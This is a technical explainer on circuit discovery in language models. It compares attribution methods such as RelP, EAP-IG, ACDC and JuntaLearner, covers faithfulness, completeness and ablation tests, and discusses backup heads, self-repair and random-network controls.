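score of u = (u(x) − u(x′)) × ∂m/∂u in the frozen model

The table shows the rules for a Llama-style model. Normalisation rescales the residual stream before each block uses it, and Swish(z) = zσ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

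| Operation | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation: z divided by its overall size | Freeze the size |
| Swish: z × σ(z) | Freeze σ(z) |
| Attention: a weighted sum of vectors from other positions | Freeze the weights |
| Gated neuron: gate × up-projection | Halve the gradient |

The last rule prevents double counting. For example, a gated neuron with a gate of 2 and an up-projection of 3 has an activation of σ(2) × 2 × 3 = 5.28. With σ(2) frozen, multiplying each input by its gradient gives 5.28 for the gate and 5.28 for the up-projection, twice the activation in total. Halving the gradients makes the scores add up to 5.28.

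None of this changes the forward pass. Researchers use the frozen model only to compute scores, then test the resulting circuit on the original model. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. In almost all of Arora and colleagues' comparisons, RelP with one backward pass gave better circuits than integrated gradients with ten.

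However, because RelP treats attention weights as constant, it gives a score of zero to a head whose only effect is to make a later head attend to "athlete" instead of "managers". GIM, the method in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), instead lets the attention weights vary and adjusts their gradients. Without the adjustment, these gradients can vanish even for influential attention scores, because attention shifts to other positions when one score falls.

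### Two toy cases

Two toy circuits illustrate the differences between these methods. Each has two units, h1 and h2, which are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the contrast input. The first outputs ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), which needs both units to be 1, like an AND gate. The second outputs min(1, h1 + h2), which needs only one of them to be 1, like an OR gate. Both circuits output 1 on the clean input and 0 on the contrast input.

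| Method | ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) | min(1, h1 + h2) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing either unit alone | Output falls by 1 | No change |
| Restoring either unit alone | No change | Output rises by 1 |
| ACDC | Keeps both | Keeps only one |
| Attribution patching, gradient at the clean input | 1 each | 0 each |
| Attribution patching, gradient at the contrast input | 0 each | 1 each |
| Integrated gradients, both units moving together | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
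| RelP | 1 each | 0.5 or 0 each |

In the OR circuit, ACDC might try removing h1 first. The output stays at 1, so ACDC leaves h1 out. Removing h2 as well would lower the output to 0, so ACDC keeps h2. The resulting circuit works but omits half of the mechanism. If ACDC had started with h2, it would have omitted the other half.

The gradient at the clean input misses both units of the OR circuit. At that input, h1 + h2 = 2, and min(1, h1 + h2) is flat around 2, so the gradient with respect to each unit is zero. Estimating the effect of removing a single unit more accurately wouldn't help, because the exact effect is also zero.

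The gradient can also miss an effect that exact removal detects. If a single unit h produced the output min(1, 2h), removing it would lower the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at the clean input would be zero. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes this problem, known as saturation, as a reason that attribution patching can leave important intermediate units out of a circuit.

Integrated gradients avoid the problem by moving both units from 0 to 1 together. In each circuit, the gradient with respect to each unit is 0 for half of the path and 1 for the other half, so it averages 0.5. This works only because the units move together. If h1 moved while h2 stayed at 1, the result would equal the exact effect of removing h1, which is zero in the OR circuit.

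RelP's scores depend on how the network keeps the output from going above 1. One way is normalisation, since dividing a positive number by its own size gives 1 whether the number is 1 or 2. RelP freezes the size at 2, so each unit scores 0.5. A network could also compute the same outputs with two neurons, as ReLU(h1 + h2) − ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1). The gradients through the two neurons are then 1 and −1, which cancel.

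Something like the OR circuit occurs in real models. GPT-2 small's circuit for working out who received a gift has backup heads that take over when the main ones are disabled. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found in *Slaying the Hydra* that scoring heads by removal gave the backups 0.74 and the main heads only 0.14. When they held other downstream components at their clean values, so that these couldn't compensate, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

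Removing h1 and h2 together would also reveal the OR circuit, but testing every set of units soon becomes impossible, since even 20 units form more than a million sets. JuntaLearner, a method by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, samples sets of heads, patches all the heads in each set at once, and learns which heads belong to the sets with the largest effects. It starts with large sets and gradually shrinks them.

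### How the methods rank

To turn a list of scores into a circuit, researchers must decide how many units or edges to keep. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, adds edges until faithfulness reaches 85%. Faithfulness is 100% when the circuit alone gives the same logit difference as the full model, and 0% when it gives the same logit difference as a model with everything ablated.

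Mueller and colleagues wanted to compare methods without relying on one cutoff, so their benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It covers four models and four kinds of task: the sentences about gifts, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a share k of the edges, the two summary scores are

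CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. CPR rewards circuits that favour the right answer strongly, even more strongly than the full model does. CMD rewards circuits that match the full model, and lower is better.

EAP-IG-inputs did best on average on both scores in 2025. EAP-IG-activations, plain EAP and a method that learns which edges to mask were not far behind. Methods that score whole units did poorly, partly because the benchmark counts a unit as all its outgoing edges. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) also found that edge scores were more faithful than unit scores, and EAP-IG beat EAP in seven of its eight comparisons.

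Arora and colleagues later added RelP to the results for Llama-3.1-8B. These are the average CMD scores over five tasks:

| Method | Average CMD |
|---|---|
| EAP | 0.08 |
| RelP on edges | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients on whole units | 0.41 |
| Attribution patching on whole units | 0.45 |
| Random edges | 0.74 |

RelP's large advantage over attribution patching on GPT-2 Large doesn't appear here. The benchmark's units are heads and whole MLP blocks, so the table gives little evidence about which method finds individual neurons best.

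Exact edge patching wasn't always the best method either. On the sentences about gifts, its CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues had used fewer examples for it because it was so slow. They also point out that it tests each edge separately, and the effects of removing single edges may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

ACDC wasn't among the methods in that ranking. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared it with EAP-IG, a faster method, on one task. In the four larger models tested, ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99% of the original accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2 to 15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to be faithful.

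Several methods have since improved on the 2025 scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. One team averaged the scores from four methods and raised CPR for GPT-2 small on the gift sentences from 1.85 (the EAP-IG-inputs score) to 2.43. Another team got strong CMD results by discarding edges whose scores changed sign when it resampled the training examples.

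The largest improvement came in September 2026, when *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reached an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. The method learns a score for every unit or edge. At each training step it picks a random circuit size, mostly keeps the highest-scoring components up to that size, pushes the rest towards their contrast values, and adjusts the scores to preserve the right answer. One training run therefore gives a ranking that works for circuits of any size.

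A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, not that they explain the model 5.6 times as well. This can happen when the search leaves out components that push the output towards the wrong answer. *Matryoshka attribution* acknowledges this problem with CPR, and also that large circuits dominate the score. Circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the range of sizes, while those with less than 1% account for a hundredth of it.

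Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with the circuits released for Matryoshka Attribution and found that Matryoshka's lead on CPR came mostly from this overshoot. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, where their totals over twelve combinations of model and task work out to an average of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka did better on a measure that gives small circuits more weight and no extra credit for overshoot, so its success isn't only an artefact of CPR. The best method depends on whether the researcher wants a small circuit that produces the right answer or one that behaves like the model, including its mistakes.

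Exact patching remains a strong baseline when there are few enough units. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' main experiments, which covered only attention heads, JuntaLearner and exact patching had the same average faithfulness score, 0.59, when the sign of each head's effect was kept. Ranking heads only by the size of their effects lowered exact patching's score to 0.50, because harmful heads then counted as useful. Exact patching took 97 minutes on Llama-3.1-8B's slowest task, compared with 14 to 16 minutes for JuntaLearner, but it was faster than JuntaLearner on the two smaller models.

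## Testing the subnetwork with the rest of the model switched off

After finding a circuit, researchers test it on new sentences. They ablate everything outside the circuit to measure its faithfulness, then ablate the circuit itself to measure its completeness.

### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

Let m be the metric, such as the average logit difference over the test sentences. Arora and colleagues put both tests on the same scale:

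faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(model without circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m(circuit) is the metric when only the circuit is left on, and m(nothing) is the metric when every unit is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.0 for the circuit alone and 1.1 for the model without the circuit. Then

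faithfulness = (3.0 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.83

completeness = (1.1 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.20

A fully ablated model can still prefer one verb, perhaps because that verb is more common. If we didn't subtract m(nothing), an empty circuit would score 0.5 / 3.5, or about 14%.

Faithfulness can fall well outside the expected range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit in the small model Pythia-70m and 0.07 for another in a Gemma model. The circuit that scores 3.48 leaves out units that lower the metric, as with the high CPR scores, so it describes the model poorly even though it favours the right answer.

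The two measures can also give conflicting results. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested circuits of 20 neurons on 16 story prompts. Faithfulness averaged 1.01, and removing the circuit typically cut the probability of the right word to 12% of its original value. But for a few words, such as "mirror", removing a small circuit that reproduced the prediction left much of the word's probability intact. The model presumably had another way to predict the word.

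Removing any large part of a model may damage it, so a test of necessity needs a control. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared each circuit with a random set containing the same number of heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

Most circuits passed, but many weren't specific to their task. For circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks found with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For circuits of single neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. A whole MLP block can be necessary for addition only because the model needs it for almost every task.

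The full model gets a perfect score on both faithfulness and completeness, so researchers also need to check for unnecessary units. Removing units one at a time isn't enough, because both units in the OR circuit would look unnecessary. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, therefore look for some set K of other units in the circuit whose removal reveals the contribution of unit v:

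minimality score of v = |m(circuit without K and v) − m(circuit without K)|

The circuit is minimal if every unit has a high score for at least one choice of K.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed these tests for a circuit in GPT-2 small, which most later methods have used as a test case. The model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

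One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. To see whether the model does this, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching. They found the heads that directly affect the names' scores, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

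| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", copy information about the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last token, read that signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
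| Name movers | 3 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At the last token, lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The name movers copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name was among its five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

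The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) pass on both the repeated name and its position. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with different names or with the two names swapped. The resulting logit difference was roughly

2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 if the signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 if the name is random. The model relies more on where the repeated name was than on which name it was.

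The role of the negative name movers is less clear. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce the penalty in training when it is wrong.

#### The scores

Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its average over sentences containing three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". An average over the original sentences would have kept the information that one name was repeated. They averaged separately for each sentence template, which preserved the grammar.

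The circuit alone had a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56, with no baseline subtracted. This figure slightly overstates the 26 heads' contribution, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLP blocks on. Ablating every MLP block after the first gave a logit difference of −1.1, meaning the wrong name had a higher logit than the correct one.

Their completeness test was stricter than the ratio above. It requires the circuit and the model to respond similarly to the removal of any set K of the circuit's heads:

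incompleteness = |m(circuit without K) − m(model without K)|

If K is empty, this difference is the gap that faithfulness measures. If K is the whole circuit, it is the numerator of the completeness ratio. There are about 67 million possible sets, so Wang and colleagues tested only random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets found by searching for the worst case. The random sets and whole classes gave low scores, but the search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

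A 13-head version of the circuit, without the backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. Measuring faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the smaller circuit, even though removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was much less complete.

Every head in the larger circuit passed the minimality test, some barely. Removing the fourth S-inhibition head after the other three lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Removing one of the backup heads lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41, even with the best choice of K.

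The circuit also suggested a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 small avoids the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra "John" had no such effect. They acknowledge that someone could have found this trick without the circuit.

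### What the backup heads turned out to be

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They removed all three name movers to check whether they had missed any others, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads were now raising the score of "Mary". The researchers put the eight with the largest direct effects in a new class, although only four of these closely resembled name movers. The other four attended to both names equally or mostly to the repeated one.

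They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would favor networks with backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2 small, but it can't explain every case.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that the backup heads also move names in ordinary text, so they may not be spares at all. On the indirect-object task, these heads began moving names when they received the input that the name movers normally get. Rushing and Nanda hypothesize that several heads can respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the first to respond usually removes the signal. On this hypothesis, ablating that head leaves the signal in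 place, and a later head responds. They also note that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have such replacements.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups were therefore already contributing in the intact model.

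Gong and colleagues also looked for backup heads without using the 2022 list. They measured the effect of removing each head, once with the name movers present and once with them gone, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. The ranking agreed well with the list, scoring 0.94 on a 0-to-1 scale where random guessing gives about 0.5. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

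The list still seems incomplete. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the response of the circuit without backups differed from the full model's by 0.47. Adding the eight heads with the greatest growth reduced this gap to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the circuit published in 2022. The main route from the repeated name to the name movers has held up well, but the backups now look less like a separate class of eight heads that take over only after a failure.

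### What to put in place of an activation

An ablated unit still has to output something. The usual choices are zero, the unit's average over some set of inputs, and its value on another input, which is known as resampling. In the previous section's example, a neuron had an activation of 2.0 on "The parents" and 0.5 on "The parent", and switching from one to the other lowered the logit difference by 0.5. If the effect is proportional to the change in activation, the three methods give three different answers:

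| Ablation on "The parents" | New activation | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.67 |
| Mean of the two prompts | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Resampled from "The parent" | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Zero ablation also removes the 0.5 of activation that the two prompts share, which doesn't indicate whether the noun is plural. This can disrupt later layers that rely on the unit's usual value, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation and resampling both keep the shared activation, but resampling also replaces the right information with wrong information when the other input has the opposite answer.

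Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) illustrate this last difference in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, where they tested a model on which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they replaced all the activations with averages, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When they instead resampled the activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because the model now had information that pointed to a wrong answer.

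The choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the indirect-object circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name should come next. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that prediction in place, so the circuit only has to include the mechanism for picking the right name.

Miller and colleagues showed this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only each character's position. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves them intact and the edge seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys them, so under that method the edge has to be in the circuit. Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit with resampling but compared the results with the zero-ablation circuit, which made three search methods look flawed. When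 Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

A circuit that works under one kind of ablation can fail completely under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used resampling to find circuits that complete the documentation of Python functions. Under mean ablation, a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B had zero accuracy, but a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still had 92%. The paper's explanation is that the choice of ablation matters more when a test ablates more of the model, which would make the smallest circuits the most sensitive.

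In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) propose replacing each unit with the constant that least damages the model's predictions. A constant can't carry information about the current input, so the remaining damage should come from losing that information rather than from a badly chosen value. The circuits they found this way were smaller and more accurate than those found with earlier kinds of ablation. I think the drawback is that the best constant has to be worked out for each task, whereas setting a unit to zero takes no such work.

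### How far the scores move

Miller and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test on the indirect-object circuit, changing one detail at a time from the method that had given 87%.

| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using means | Lower |
| Stop distinguishing between token positions | Lower |
| Compute the means from more sentences | Higher |
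| Average the percentages for each sentence | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges between heads at particular positions but tested it by ablating nodes. In a node test, heads inside the circuit can still affect each other through connections that the circuit diagram doesn't include. Ablating every edge outside the diagram removes those connections too, so this test matches the original claim better. With mean ablation, it gave a median score well above 100%, so some of the removed connections must reduce the model's preference for the right name.

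The order of averaging matters because percentages become unstable when the model's logit difference is small. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the model and 3 for the circuit on one sentence, and 0.1 for the model and 0.5 for the circuit on another. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%.

The scores also vary widely between sentences. The middle half spans up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers are in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average partly because sentences where it overshoots offset sentences where it falls short. Miller and colleagues found similar variation in an older circuit for Python documentation, where edge ablation gave much better results with means than with resampling.

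They advise testing edges if the circuit consists of edges, testing token positions if it specifies them, and otherwise stating exactly what the test did. Other researchers have since added more controls. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all of its random sets. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes statistical tests that Shi and colleagues proposed in 2024 for whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit and whether the circuit is minimal.

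### When removing a unit changes nothing

The backup heads taking over is one example of a wider problem. McGrath and colleagues gave a model 1,209 prompts about facts, ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer added directly to the score of the model's top answer. A later attention layer often added more than it had before the ablation, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the drop in score that the ablation had caused.

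Rushing and Nanda found the same thing for single heads in several families of models. They measured it as

compensation = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the compensation is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Removing a head can lower a logit by less than the head added, even if no backup component takes over. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that small sets of neurons often do this, though the neurons differ between prompts.

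Normalisation can also compensate for an ablated head. Ablating a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so dividing the stream by its size scales up everything that remains. If the logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5, removing the head leaves 9.5, but scaling that up by 2% gives 9.69, so the apparent loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. On average, this effect made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though Rushing and Nanda treat that as a rough figure. Zero ablation can change the size of the stream the most, and zero-ablating a helpful head sometimes even raised the right token's logit.

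Most of the backup heads' growth in importance in GPT-2 small isn't caused by changes in normalisation. When Gong and colleagues repeated their experiment with the normalisation fixed at its original values, the backup heads kept about 80% of that growth.

Some of the cancelling happens even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer added to the residual stream. They saw this in five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, but not in GPT-2. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed too. Removing a layer's output in these models therefore also removes some of the next layer's correction, so results from GPT-2 may be a poor guide to how large an effect an ablation will show in them.

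If removing a head changes nothing, the head may be irrelevant, another component may be replacing it, or a later component may have been cancelling its output. Researchers can distinguish these cases by holding the later components at their original values, which reveals the head's direct contribution. They can also remove the head together with its suspected replacements. Gong and colleagues reported that, on the indirect-object task, removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

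Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about circuits research despite this. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when compensation hides part of their effect. A search is more likely to wrongly include or omit borderline heads. Compensation also varies a lot from token to token, so researchers can't correct for it by scaling every score by the same factor.

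### What a report of a circuit should state

A faithfulness of 87% means little without the details of the test. A report should give:

- the prompts, the metric and the order of averaging
- the metric for the full model, the circuit alone, the model without the circuit and the fully ablated model
- whether the test ablated nodes or edges, at which token positions, and which parts of the model it left on
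- the values that replaced the ablated activations, and the inputs they came from
- the spread of scores across individual prompts
- the size of the circuit, and the results for random sets of the same size
- any checks for compensation, such as removing several units together

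## Ruling out rival and accidental circuits

A circuit can get a perfect faithfulness score and still be the wrong explanation. Another circuit may score just as well, or the test sentences may all allow the same shortcut. Some methods also find convincing structure in networks that have learned nothing, and some experiments themselves cause the effect that seems to come from the network.

### Circuits that fit equally well

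*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues that interpretability needs stricter statistics, gives a minimal example that works like the earlier OR circuit. Units A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Under zero ablation, the circuits containing only A, only B, and both units are therefore all perfectly faithful.

Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. With ten copies instead of two, there would be 1,023 faithful circuits, ten of them with a single unit.

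The completeness test rules out A alone, because removing A leaves the output unchanged. Another way to separate the candidates is to set one unit to a value it wouldn't normally have and see which circuit predicts the result.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
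| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units is right every time. This was easy to find because both pathways in the example were known. In a large model, a second pathway may be active only in some contexts, so researchers don't know in advance which interventions will reveal it.

Both the location of the units and the function they compute can be ambiguous. If units A and B always have the same value on ordinary inputs, then "A or B", "A and B" and "a copy of A" all describe the output correctly. Telling these descriptions apart requires giving A and B different values.

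*The Dead Salmons* draws on 2025 experiments on this problem by Méloux and colleagues. They trained very small networks on simple logical functions, exhaustively listed the possible explanations in terms of logic gates, and tested each one with the field's usual criteria. Some researchers find a circuit and then interpret it, while others start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues found multiple answers at every stage of both approaches. Many incompatible circuits remained even when circuits had to be both faithful and minimal. Logical functions have very few possible inputs, which leaves more room for ambiguity than thousands of varied sentences would, but a language model has vastly more candidate circuits.

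One reply is that a network needn't have a single correct explanation. A programmer can truthfully describe the same program as sorting a list, running a merge sort or moving bytes around in memory. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this and holds that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose. It adds that once researchers have fixed the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error, how well each explanation does is objective.

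That reply works for explanations at different levels of detail, which don't contradict each other, but not for the two one-unit circuits above, which predict different outputs when someone sets A to 1. If the evidence can't show which of several rival circuits is correct, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

### Results from networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to track the photographs' emotional content. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

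*The Dead Salmons* reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. Some patterns in its activations correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive. A standard correction for the number of tests should remove correlations this weak, but it doesn't solve a related problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on the trained BERT detected sentiment much better than guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies.

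Random layers can scramble the information in words without destroying it. In another experiment, a probe on the word vectors of the small model Pythia-160m explained about 45% of the variance in the latitude and longitude of named places. After the vectors had passed through random layers, the figure was still about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the model. Training therefore added some geographical structure, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

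The comparison with random networks gives a simple significance test:

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + random networks tested)

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches. Other controls shuffle the labels, randomise only one block or use a partly trained model, and each tests something slightly different.

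Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of check on sparse autoencoders trained on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of the same models with random weights. Another language model described 100 features from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to judge which words in new examples activated them. In many settings, the accuracy scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random models, although the gap was wider for the smallest models. The scores fell to about chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word received fresh random noise as its vector.

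Features in later layers of the trained models tended to respond to a wider range of words, while those in the random models mostly continued to respond to one word or a few. A description such as "the word 'serendipitous'" can therefore be accurate and get a high score without revealing anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend random baselines and a separate measure of how abstract each feature is.

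### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

For a circuit that chooses between "are" and "is", random circuits from the same trained model are a better control than a random network, because a random network has no preference between the two words to explain.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, combined such comparisons with three stricter tests:

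- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the inputs and lower on the other half. They allowed anything between 40 and 60%.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores on individual inputs should bear no relation to the full model's.
- Minimality: every edge should matter more than an irrelevant one. To estimate how much an irrelevant edge matters, they added a random path to the circuit, removed one of its edges and measured the change.

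They applied these tests to six known circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were certain. The other four included the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley", and the greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

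| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The greater-than and indirect-object circuits are in GPT-2 small, and the induction and Python circuits are in much smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

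The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences between the circuit's scores and the model's, so a circuit that scores 1% below the model on every sentence fails, while one that scores far too high on half of the sentences and far too low on the rest passes. A circuit can also pass the equivalence or independence test because there were too few inputs to detect a problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

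All four circuits discovered in trained models did better against random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, even when the random circuits were 90% as large as the whole model. But large random circuits are easier to beat than their size suggests. If a random circuit includes each edge with a probability of 90%, it contains all the edges of a particular 20-edge circuit only about 12% of the time, and missing one important edge may be enough to ruin it. Beating random circuits is good evidence that the chosen edges matter, but it doesn't establish that the circuit is complete or that its interpretation is right.

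Removing a circuit can do more damage than removing the entire model. Shi and colleagues found this for the indirect-object and greater-than circuits when they replaced activations with those from a contrast prompt, but not when they set the activations to zero. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by.

### From one sentence template to another

Testing a circuit on new sentences from the same template can show whether it depends on particular words, but not whether the model uses the same circuit for sentences with a different structure. This is because a shortcut that works for one sentence in the template may work for all of them.

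*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gives an extreme example from GPT-2. It applies a circuit found on a single sentence, "The senators like to watch television shows and", to a sentence about teachers that also contains the singular noun "parent". On the second sentence, the full model gave plural verbs a probability 0.12 higher than singular ones. The circuit found on that sentence favored plural verbs by 0.07, but the circuit from the first sentence favored singular verbs by 0.22. A circuit that matched the verb to the nearest noun could behave this way, since "shows" is plural and "parent" is singular, although other explanations are possible.

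A circuit selected using many prompts can still fail on new ones. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) studied tasks involving ordered cycles, such as months, weekdays and musical notes. In a Qwen model, all seven circuits passed the sufficiency test on the prompts used to select them, but only three scored above 0.80 on held-out prompts. The circular arrangement of the items inside the model carried over to new templates in all seven cases, so finding the same representation across two sets of prompts doesn't guarantee that the same circuit will work on both.

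Edge overlap is a poor test of whether two circuits are different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuits found on two halves of the same dataset scored only 0.58, while random edge sets of the same size scored 0.026. The paper therefore also tested each circuit on the other's prompts, and treated failure in both directions as evidence of separate mechanisms.

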